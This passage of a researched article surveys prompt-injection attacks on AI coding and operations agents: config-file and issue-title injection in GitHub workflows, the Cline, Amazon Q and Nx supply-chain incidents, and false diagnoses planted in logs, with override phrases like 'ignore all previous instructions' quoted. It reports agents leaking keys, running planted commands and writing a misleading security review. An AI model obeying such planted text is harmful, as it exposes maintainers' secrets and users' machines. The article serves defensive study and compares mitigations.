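All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, but Microsoft also reports real injection attempts in public repositories, which prompted its investigation. In one attempt, on a fork of a large documentation project, someone filed an issue disguised as a request for diagnostic features. The agent found the right page, added an invisible image tag containing malicious code and proposed the change. If a maintainer had merged it, the page could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the person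 was using the fork to test the attack before trying it elsewhere. By then, an attacker had used prompt injection as one step in an attack that led to an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline.

### How common exposed workflows are

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched 13,392 workflows from 10,792 projects for these vulnerabilities. Their program reads workflow files without running them and traces where untrusted text can end up. It flagged 519 potential vulnerabilities. The researchers judged 496 of these exploitable by an outsider or low-privilege contributor, and 343 were previously unknown.

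That is roughly one exploitable vulnerability per 27 workflows. Most maintainers who use these agents have therefore probably not left this route open, or at least not in a way the program can detect. But GitHub hosts tens of thousands of such workflows, so even a low rate leaves many projects exposed.

Some of these vulnerabilities exist even when the agent has no dangerous tools. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of a workflow from OpenAI's Codex project, in which an agent reads a new issue and suggests labels, and a script then applies them with the project's permissions. A stranger who influences the agent's answer can therefore influence what the script does. Wrong labels do little damage, but a script that used an agent's answer to choose which version to release would be far more dangerous.

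They also examined 1,033 actions, the ready-made components people use to build workflows, and found that only 21 let a maintainer control who may trigger them. This figure overstates the problem, because about 300 of the actions don't use a language model and the popular Anthropic and OpenAI agents are among those with this control.

The researchers prioritised 187 of the unknown vulnerabilities for disclosure and received 26 replies. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases. Those who didn't reply may still have looked into the problem, but many projects have no one responsible for answering such reports.

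### Testing attacks on live workflows

GitInject, a test framework by Isbarov and colleagues, provides the most systematic evidence on which attacks work. It creates a new GitHub project, installs a real workflow, submits a malicious pull request or issue and lets GitHub run the workflow. It then checks the outcome through GitHub's interface, for example by looking for a leaked token in a comment, and deletes the project. The researchers owned every project they attacked.

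The tests covered eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. Of these, 15 succeeded against at least one model. Each attack ran five times per model, and on GitHub either all five runs succeeded or all five failed.

The attacks differ greatly in severity. Some stole tokens or model keys, and one made Cline's agent list the owner's private projects. Four of the 15 successful attacks were "denial of wallet", in which an outsider submits a huge pull request to make the agent do expensive work. One such pull request cost the project's owner $1.11, or $0.32 if the agent refused the work, so the harm is small unless someone sends thousands.

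Other attacks corrupted the agent's judgment without stealing anything. In one, a pull request added code to block forged requests to a website by checking a secret token. The code compared the submitted token with the correct one using an ordinary equality test, which can stop at the first wrong character. An attacker who measures response times may therefore be able to guess the token piece by piece. A safe comparison takes the same time however many characters match.

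The same pull request added a project guidance file with an instruction for the reviewing agent to ignore comparisons in security code, on the grounds that a separate team reviewed them. Claude followed the instruction, wrote that the code handled tokens appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers left out the guidance file, Claude found the flaw. A maintainer reading the first review would have no reason to suspect that Claude had missed a flaw.

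### Pull-request text and config files compared

The guidance file attack used config-file injection. Coding agents look for files with names such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's and GEMINI.md for Google's. Maintainers use these files to explain a project's conventions, and Anthropic's pipeline agent tells the model to "always read and follow" its file. But the checkout step includes changes submitted by strangers, so a stranger can add or replace the file that tells the agent how to review those changes.

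The table gives the number of attacks that worked against each model. It leaves out denial of wallet and two tests on Cline's agent.

| Model | Attacks in pull-request or issue text | Config-file attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
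| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In a test of nine models, six resisted every injection in pull-request or issue text, but seven complied with both config-file attacks. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them. The test did not cover models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Newer models are not necessarily safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most capable Gemini model in the test and complied with both config-file attacks.

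The researchers also tested the same request for the Gemini key in both channels. None of the three Gemini models revealed the key in any of the five runs when the request was in the pull request's description, but all three revealed it every time when the request was in GEMINI.md. The attack therefore worked because of where the request was placed, not how it was worded. A model can learn to treat a stranger's description as untrusted, but it has little reason to treat GEMINI.md that way, because its own software presents the file as the owner's guidance.

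Rewording the attacks made no difference either. The researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty paraphrases worked when placed in a config file but failed when placed in the pull request's description.

Five runs per attack is a small sample, however. If an attack fails in all n runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that the researchers use (the Wilson interval) is

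z² / (n + z²), where z ≈ 1.96.

After five runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43.4%, and one that worked every time could have a true success rate as low as 56.6%. It would take 73 consecutive failures to bring the upper limit down to 5%. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If an attack works one time in ten, twenty independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, although a maintainer might notice the attempts.

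Guan and Microsoft both successfully attacked Anthropic's agents through ordinary pull-request or issue text, the same channel through which all three Claude models resisted attacks in GitInject. Different models, settings and wording could explain the different results. The successful attacks are another reason not to read "0 of 4" as safe. The models resisted the particular attacks in GitInject, but a patient attacker can write others.

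The config-file results seem to apply most directly to projects that have made the model key available to outsiders' pull requests, or to contributors who can create a branch in the project itself. Stored secrets are normally unavailable to forks, so the researchers changed the trigger of Google's workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`, an option Google documents with a security warning. They left the Claude and OpenAI reviewers on `pull_request`, where a stranger's fork would normally receive no model key and the agent could not start. Guan adds the same caution about forks to his own findings.

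Config-file injection also worked on two code-hosting services besides GitHub. The researchers wrote similar Claude workflows for GitLab and Hugging Face, and both config-file attacks succeeded in all five runs on each. On Hugging Face, the agent also leaked its token in all five runs when the instruction came from the pull request's description. The researchers suspect that this agent treats the description and the config file as equally trustworthy, but they didn't confirm it.

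### Why simulated tests mislead

Most earlier tests of prompt injection use a simulator that returns invented results instead of running the agent's commands. This is safe and takes few resources, but the findings can be wrong if an attack depends on what a real runner contains.

Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 succeeded on GitHub.

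| Simulator | Real attacks missed | False alarms | Overall agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results more often than AgentDojo did, but only because they predicted that every attack would fail. A company that chose a test by overall accuracy would therefore pick one that missed every successful attack.

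The misses occur because the simulated runner lacks the settings file in which a real runner's checkout step saves the repository token. On a real runner, an agent that follows a malicious instruction to read this file obtains the token. In the simulator, the agent follows the same instruction but gets nothing, so the simulator records a failed attack. The false alarms occur when a simulator lets an agent send data to an outside address that the real network would block.

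The choice of attacks partly explains the size of the gap. Six of the ten underlying tasks depended on things that exist only on a live runner, so the simulators were bound to do badly on them. The comparison shows how a simulator can miss a serious vulnerability, but 71.4% is not a general error rate for AgentDojo, which was not designed to reproduce a pipeline.

Live testing can also show that an alarming attack does not work for outsiders. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest ideas, and it proposed hiding instructions in the error message of a failing test. An agent that repairs failed runs would read the message and move the project's release label to unreviewed code. When the researchers tried this from the project owner's account, it worked all five times. The workflow never started when they tried it from a stranger's fork, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves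 empty for forks. A simulator would have reported a serious vulnerability open to anyone, but only contributors with write access could exploit it.

### What the defences stop and what they cost

The researchers then tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agent five legitimate review tasks, such as spotting missing tests or outdated documentation, to measure how much useful work each defence prevented.

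| Defence | Attacks that still work | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Credential persistence off | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restricted tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Markdown files removed before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Only trusted authors can trigger the agent | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Cheap stack: persistence off, restricted tools, Markdown removed | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
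| Full stack: cheap stack plus trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Turning off credential persistence stops the checkout step from leaving the repository token on the runner's disk. It takes one line in the workflow file and didn't reduce the useful work done in the test, so there is little reason not to do it, even in workflows without an agent. It doesn't protect the model key, which the agent's own software holds in memory, or prevent a corrupted review.

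Restricting the agent's tools stopped the thefts that relied on shell commands, but also blocked one useful task that needed them. It couldn't stop the attacks on the agent's judgment, because an agent needs no special tool to overlook a flaw.

Removing Markdown files, the format used for CLAUDE.md and its equivalents, keeps the agent from trusting a stranger's instructions in them, but it also hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer. The protection may not last, because vendors keep adding other kinds of file that their agents load automatically. The researchers mention Google's custom commands, which use a different format, as an untested route of attack. Excluding every agent configuration file that comes from an untrusted branch would be a more general remedy, but the vendor decides which files those are and can change the list with each release.

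The cheap stack combines these three measures but still allows two attacks, denial of wallet and pull request descriptions that persuade the agent to approve bad code. Isbarov and colleagues recommend this stack for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work.

The full stack stops all nine attacks, but the trusted-author rule does too by itself, and it blocks one useful task instead of two. The extra measures therefore add no protection in this test, though they would matter if a trusted author's account were compromised or if a malicious guidance file had already entered the project by another route. The trusted-author rule also has a drawback that the five tasks capture poorly. It stops the agent from reviewing strangers' pull requests, which are the reason many public projects have the agent.

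Letting the agent advise but not merge stopped none of the attacks in the researchers' scoring, because the agent still leaked its secrets or wrote a misleading review. The scoring slightly understates the value of this restriction, since a person who has to merge the change may catch the bad code if they do more than read the agent's verdict.

With only five useful tasks and nine attacks, small differences between rows mean little. Larger differences are easier to trust because they have clear causes, such as an attack failing when the token it needs is absent.

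Microsoft offers a simpler design principle, the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent in a pipeline should never be able to read untrusted text, access secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally all at once. An agent that reviews strangers' code must read untrusted text and publish its review, so under this rule it should hold no secrets. That is difficult when the agent's own process holds the key it uses to call its model. A stricter design would keep the key in a separate process that calls the model on the agent's behalf, so that the agent could not read the key. Microsoft also advises maintainers to state in the agent's instructions that everything in an issue or pull request is untrusted, but it treats this as an additional layer that blocks simple attacks.

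### How the vendors patched, and whom they told

The vendors mostly blocked the demonstrated attack and left the underlying arrangement in place.

| Product | What the vendor changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Blocked the command that lists running programs; added security advice to the documentation | Broad access to other commands |
| Google's Gemini pipeline agent | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions | The same tools |
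| GitHub Copilot agent | Announced no specific fix; said it was exploring further restrictions | Secrets in the parent program |
| Claude Code Action | Stopped the file-reading tool from opening several sensitive system files | The file-reading tool's access to other files |

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the Google change and reports Guan's view that it doesn't alter the basic threat. He had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, but he pointed out in his own post that an agent could get the same information by reading system files directly. Two weeks later, Microsoft reported to Anthropic that the file-reading tool in Claude Code Action could do almost that. The two reports concern separate products, so Anthropic's first fix had not failed, but the second report illustrates the weakness of blocking one path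 at a time. Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and forbidding everything else.

Anthropic fixed the problem on 5 May 2026, within six days of Microsoft's report, and Microsoft published its account a month later. The vendors gave Guan's findings less publicity. Anthropic rated his attack critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid him $100. Google paid him $1,337. GitHub closed his report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then reopened it after he sent more evidence, and paid him $500.

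None of the three issued a public advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. (Microsoft owns GitHub.) Many companies use that catalogue to decide what to update. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that he knew some users were still running vulnerable versions they had pinned. Pinning fixes a workflow to one exact version of a component, which protects against a malicious update but also keeps out security fixes until someone changes the version by hand.

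The vendors have a partial defence, but it better supports issuing a different kind of warning than issuing none. Anthropic said that its security-review agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and GitHub called its problem an architectural limitation. If a weakness comes from how a maintainer combines an agent with secrets and text from strangers, a new version won't remove it, and a CVE with instructions to update could falsely reassure people. Maintainers still need a warning because they can't avoid a dangerous combination that nobody has told them about.

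Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and waited for the agreed disclosure period to end before publishing. They warn that the vendors may have changed their products since the tests, so some of the attacks may no longer work. The researchers also released working versions of all eleven attacks. Maintainers can use them to test their workflows, as can attackers to target any project still running an unpatched version.

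## Compromised software releases that involve AI agents

An attacker who takes over a pipeline agent can also harm people who have never dealt with the project, because pipelines publish software. Programmers install other people's packages from public registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, and many programs update automatically. Anyone who holds a package's publishing key can choose what its users receive in the next release. In February 2026 an outsider obtained such a key for Cline, an open-source coding agent that runs in a code editor or from the command line.

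### From an issue title to a publishing key

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new GitHub issue and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The workflow pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands, so a stranger could put instructions in a title to make Claude run code on the runner.

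The maintainers had limited the agent's own permissions. *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the attack (Rizwan, 2026), reports that the workflow's repository token let the agent read the code and edit issues but not change the code. The publishing keys were not on that runner. Someone who listed the credentials the agent could read would have concluded that an attacker could only vandalise issues and steal a model key.

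That list leaves out the build cache, which stores components that one job has downloaded so that later jobs don't have to fetch them. Suppose the volunteer's calendar program uses a component that formats dates. One job downloads it and saves a copy, and a nightly job that publishes test versions loads the copy and runs it. Anyone who can replace the saved copy can run their own code in the nightly job, with access to that job's secrets. Security engineers call this cache poisoning. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) described it on GitHub well before Cline used an agent.

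Cline's triage agent and nightly release job shared a cache. GitHub didn't let a job overwrite a cached item, but an attacker could cause GitHub to delete the item and then save another in its place. A November 2025 change to GitHub's deletion rules had cut the time this took from up to a day to minutes. An assessment of what an agent can do therefore has to include what any job can do if it later runs something the agent can write.

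Cline's nightly job held keys for npm and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions. The keys were nominally for test versions, but Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that they could also publish production releases. The marketplaces tie a key to the publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used the same npm package for its nightly and production versions.

### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

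Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. He followed up by email and direct message, got no substantive answer and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, but someone else had already found the weakness.

Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of the project. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports, based on an archive of GitHub activity, that an unknown user copied Khan's method and tried it on the real project twelve days before Khan published.

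| Stage | What Khan showed | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes the agent run code | Worked in every attempt on his copy | Opened a malicious issue on Cline's project on 28 January and closed it about five minutes later |
| A poisoned cache reaches the nightly job | Inferred it from Cline's workflow files; had used the technique elsewhere | Probably caused the unusual nightly failures between 31 January and 3 February |
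| The job's publishing keys leak | Described it as the consequence | Obtained a working npm token |
| An unauthorised release goes out | Described it as the consequence | Published a package on 17 February |

The evidence linking the malicious issue to the stolen token is circumstantial. Bargury couldn't recover the code that the issue told the agent to fetch, and Khan wrote that he couldn't be sure the nightly failures began with the triage agent. But the copied wording, the timing and the later use of a real token make other explanations much less likely, and Cline's post-mortem describes the same attack route.

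Cline could still have prevented the release after Khan's disclosure. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working Cline credentials, and Khan forwarded the message. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old keys, but its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

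Someone used this token on 17 February to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It stayed available for about eight hours, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems also download packages. The program itself was identical to the previous release, but the attacker had added an install script, which npm runs automatically on the user's machine. The script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent.

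Rizwan writes that OpenClaw poses no security risk and that nobody accessed user data. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells package monitoring, says it is dangerous to install on someone's machine without asking, because it can run commands, read the whole disk and keep running in the background after a restart. He also cites a severe flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected only versions before 2026.1.29, and the script requested the latest version. The known harm was therefore small. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point, partly because the same account had probed a test project that another company had set up for bug hunters.

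An attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole Cline users' passwords. Cline's editor extension had far more users, with 5 million installs by Cline's count, and many copies update automatically. Cline replaced the marketplace keys on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised extension releases.

### Instructions hidden in the Amazon Q extension

Cline's attacker used an agent to get into the release process. Seven months earlier, another attacker had put instructions for an agent into a release of the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's AI coding assistant to the editor Visual Studio Code.

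According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used a GitHub token with too many permissions in the project's build configuration to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. A companion AWS bulletin (2025) explains that if the build service automatically built an outsider's pull request, code in the request could read such a token from the build machine's memory, so this part of the attack did not require an AI agent.

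The added code contained a prompt telling the assistant to return the user's computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. To delete the cloud resources, the assistant was to use AWS's command-line tool, which uses whatever AWS credentials are already on the machine. On an administrator's laptop, the attacker would therefore have gained an administrator's rights without stealing a password.

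The prompt never reached the assistant. AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing and that no customer's environment changed. Tenable, a security company, published a slightly more precise description of the vulnerability, which says the code started when a user opened the extension but the error stopped it from calling the Q command-line program. SC Media reported that the hacker claimed to have broken the code deliberately, as a warning about Amazon's "security theater", but nobody can verify the motive. Either way, Amazon's release checks let the code through, and customers were safe only because it didn't work.

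The attacker inserted the prompt on 13 July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service*. AWS revoked the token, then published its bulletin on 23 July. It also withdrew the version from distribution.

### Nx and the AI tools already on victims' machines

The attack on Nx a month later succeeded. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts its weekly downloads at 4.6 million, while Nx's developers put them closer to 6 million.

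The attack on Nx began much like the one on Cline, except that no model read the malicious text. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, that a workflow that checked pull request titles handled them unsafely, so the runner executed commands hidden in a title. The workflow's repository token had write access because the project still used an old GitHub default. The attacker used that token to run the publishing workflow with an altered script, which leaked the npm publishing token. On 26 August 2025 the attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed on npm for four hours.

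An install script in these packages used ordinary code to collect environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens from the victim's computer. The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval prompts switched off and asked it in plain English to list files that might be valuable. The malware then uploaded the collected data to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

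Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed, and that investigators verified over 2,000 of those secrets as genuine. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the public projects. Attackers used leaked tokens to make over 6,700 private projects public, many of which contained further passwords and keys. These projects belonged to at least 480 accounts, and one organisation had more than 700 exposed.

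The AI tools contributed little to this, and the ordinary code did most of the damage. About half the victims had at least one of the tools installed, but some copies lacked credit or a valid login, and Claude sometimes required a person to accept the no-approval mode first. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's default restriction to the current project folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches, and many other searches found only Nx's own harmless files. Overall, the AI step succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files it helped to steal held fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets.

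The attacker changed the English request at least twice during those four hours. One version told the tool that it was carrying out an authorised security test, which Wiz found led to refusals. A more persuasive request might succeed more often. The success rate for models from August 2025 can't be used to predict how current models would respond.

### What agents change about supply-chain attacks

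Attackers compromised software releases long before AI agents existed. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 affected npm packages across three recent attacks, including one on Nx. In May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes, according to Rapid7. As at Cline, the attacker poisoned a cache shared with the release job. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that the attacker got in without involving an agent, through an ordinary pull request that made a badly configured workflow run the attacker's code. Khan and Rizwan both say that the attack on Cline was new only in how it combined known techniques.

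The agent made one step of that combination easier. Rizwan now thinks that giving shell access to an agent that reads strangers' text is equivalent to giving shell access to every GitHub user.

Plain-language payloads change what defenders have to look for. A security scanner can recognise code that deletes files, but an English paragraph asking an assistant to delete them contains no such code, and an attacker can reword it in minutes. The attacker also doesn't need to know how each victim's computer or cloud account is arranged, because the assistant can find out. However, the attacker depends on an assistant that may be missing, be misconfigured or refuse the request, as the Nx figures show.

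Borrowing a user's permissions is less novel, since malware running under a programmer's account could already read that person's files and call the AWS command-line tool without an assistant. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes the Nx method as an evolution of "living off the land", the established practice of abusing trusted programs that a victim has already installed. An assistant is a particularly versatile program of this kind, and because users expect it to read files and issue cloud commands, it is harder to notice when someone else is directing it. Approval prompts offer no protection if the malware can start the assistant with them turned off.

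### Separate caches and short-lived publishing keys

Cline has stopped using caches in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Builds take a few minutes longer, which Khan considers worthwhile for a release that outsiders can't tamper with through the cache. GitHub later made a similar separation automatic: since June 2026, a workflow that people without write permission can trigger may read the main branch's cache but not write to it, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). That should stop an attacker from getting from the triage agent to the nightly job. It would not have helped Nx, where the attacker ran the publishing workflow directly.

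Cline and Nx also replaced their permanent npm tokens with trusted publishing. With this method, npm records which project and workflow may publish a package instead of issuing the project a permanent token. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a short-lived token that proves the workflow's identity. If Cline's nightly job had used only this method, a token stolen around the start of February would have been useless on the 17th.

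A project that switches to trusted publishing also has to revoke its old token. Likhith reports that Cline's earlier legitimate releases already used trusted publishing, while Rizwan lists using it exclusively among the changes made after the attack. Both can be right if Cline had adopted trusted publishing but left an older token working. When Cline revokes a credential, it now checks the credential itself instead of relying on a management page.

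A short-lived token can still be stolen while it is valid. TanStack used trusted publishing, but the attacker's code took the token from the release runner's memory and immediately published with it. Nx therefore requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. This is slower, and it protects users only if that person notices an unauthorized release. Khan also recommends publishing nightly versions as a separate package under a separate identity, so that an attacker who steals a test key can't use it to publish to ordinary users.

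### Signed provenance and delayed updates

Provenance is a signed record of the source project, workflow and exact code version used to build a package. Missing provenance helped identify malicious releases in two of these attacks. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the Cline release 14 minutes after publication, partly because it lacked the record that earlier releases had. Nx's developers knew from the missing record that the malicious packages had not come through their pipeline. But npm doesn't reject packages without provenance, so people could still install the compromised releases.

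The TanStack packages had valid provenance records. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, explains that the records correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow because the attacker had published from inside that workflow. The signature did not verify whether the workflow had loaded poisoned components first. A valid record therefore doesn't show that a package is safe, although a missing record is a good reason to reject a package from a project that normally supplies one.

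Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new releases. StepSecurity sells a check that blocks packages less than two days old, because it says most such attacks are discovered within 24 hours. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but a two-day wait would have kept out the Cline release, which was withdrawn after eight hours, and the Nx packages, which were removed after four. It might not have kept out the Amazon Q extension, since ten days passed between the reported insertion of the prompt and AWS's bulletin.

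Waiting also delays security fixes, so a team needs a way to let urgent ones through. If everyone waited, no early users would be left to discover attacks, but automated monitors can still find some because they inspect packages as soon as they appear. StepSecurity's monitor flagged the Cline release in 14 minutes. A two-day delay would not stop an attack designed to stay dormant for a week, however many people were watching.

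## Operations agents that act on logs and alerts

When a company's software breaks, monitoring software alerts an engineer, who finds the cause and repairs it. Operations agents now do some of this work. Some only recommend a repair for the engineer to carry out, while others make the change themselves. These agents mostly read records written by machines. Strangers can put text in those records, just as they can in a pull request, but the records look more trustworthy.

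### From an alert to a repair

Suppose an online bakery's customers suddenly can't pay. The number of failed requests passes a limit, triggering an alert that starts the agent. The agent collects telemetry, the records a running system keeps of its own behaviour. Telemetry includes logs of individual events, metrics such as memory use, and traces that follow one request from service to service. The agent concludes that a new version of the payment service is faulty, restores the previous version and checks that payments work again.

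| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Alert | It is a false alarm, or one fault sets off alerts in several services |
| Collection | The agent misses the relevant entry or reads text that an outsider planted |
| Diagnosis | The agent blames the database, which only reported the payment service's errors |
| Repair | A restart cuts off customers whose payments were still going through |
| Check | The alert clears but the fault remains |

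An agent that checks only one sign of a system's health can easily miss a failure. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a group of cooperating operations agents on a service that was running the wrong program. Every component appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. The agents kept looking for the cause only because they had sent those requests in addition to checking the components.

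Two automated systems can also undo each other's work. If the bakery's database is overloaded, the agent might cut the number of copies of the payment service from ten to four. An autoscaler, a program that adds copies when requests queue up, then raises the number back to ten. The database overloads again, the alert returns and the agent makes the same cut, even though both programs are following their rules correctly. STRATUS has a lock that lets only one of its own agents change the system at a time, but the lock wouldn't restrain the bakery's autoscaler, and Chen and colleagues assume that no other agent is making changes.

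### How outsiders write into the logs

Web servers usually log a failed request with details the visitor sent, such as a page address or user name, which engineers may need to find the fault. Anyone who can cause an error on a public website can therefore choose some of the text in its logs.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automatically plants an attacker's text in the telemetry read by AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents. The tool explores a public site to find the addresses that accept input. It then sends faulty requests, such as requests for pages that don't exist, with the attacker's text in the fields it can change. On a demonstration social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the text. The burst of errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent.

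The planted text gives a false explanation for the errors and recommends a matching repair. In one example, it attributed missing pages to an outdated web server and recommended upgrading from a new package source, which the attacker would control. To the agent, following this advice looks like completing its task. In one run, the agent added the server's real version number to its report, which made the false diagnosis more convincing.

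The researchers tested the attack on three applications, using two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs. The repairs were adding a malicious package source, downgrading software to a version with a known flaw, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in about 90% of the 180 trials (96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1).

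A trial counted as a successful attack if another model judged that the agent's proposed repair matched the one the attacker wanted. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 trials by hand and found no misjudgments. Attackers would presumably succeed less often against supervised agents, because an engineer might reject the proposed repair. The applications also had no real faults during the tests, so the agent had few other explanations to choose from.

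The researchers tried ten stock prompt-injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and none worked. In over half of those runs, the agent recognised an attack. However, prompt-injection detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all of the false diagnoses, and a third detector, DataSentinel, caught only 15%.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) similarly reports that direct commands to override instructions were ineffective against GPT-4o mini when it read security logs. However, text that gave the model a new persona could corrupt its classifications. The model's summaries were easier to manipulate than its classifications or suggested repairs.

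### Newer models and planted commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026. Shah planted 32 malicious commands in realistic Amazon cloud records and tested each one five times on each model, with ten harmless records for comparison. The test software intercepted the models' commands before they could take effect.

| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Did so when told not to carry out fixes | Ran a dangerous command after reading harmless records |
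|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o did better in Shah's study than in the 2025 study by Pasquini and colleagues, but Shah's main measure counted only exact copies of the planted command, while the 2025 study counted any equivalent proposal. In both studies, how the command was disguised mattered. GPT-4o resisted a command marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five runs, but followed one that cited a fake company procedure in all five.

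A model that notices an attack may still do something dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command, but in 19% of trials it ran a different command that Shah classed as dangerous. It never ran a dangerous command after reading the harmless records. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outsider and ran the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

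Some of the harmless records included the commands staff had used to resolve past incidents. An agent that treats such a record as an instruction may repeat an old repair even when no attacker is involved.

Telling the agent to investigate without making repairs nearly eliminated exact copying in every model except Llama, but it also gives up the automatic repair that the company presumably wanted. Shah's agents could issue any command, so a production agent with fewer tools would do less harm. The classification of dangerous commands relied on simple, unvalidated text patterns.

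Google's screening product detected none of the 32 commands and Microsoft's detected one, although both detected the same text when it was not in a log. Shah attributes the misses to timestamps, error codes and service names, which make a planted command look like routine operational text.

### Removing strangers' words from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues propose a filter that replaces visitors' text in telemetry with labels, so it doesn't need to recognise malicious text. Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the attack tool with a harmless marker word and finds every telemetry entry in which the marker appears. A language model then writes a template for each kind of entry, separating the fields a visitor can fill from the rest. If someone later enters a paragraph of false advice as a user name, the agent receives only "User#12" when it requests the telemetry. The same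 text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect when one name keeps causing errors.

The filter blocked every attack when the researchers repeated their tests. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because the defender found the vulnerable fields with the same tool the attacker used to fill them. An attacker could still use a field the tool missed, or plant text somewhere other than telemetry.

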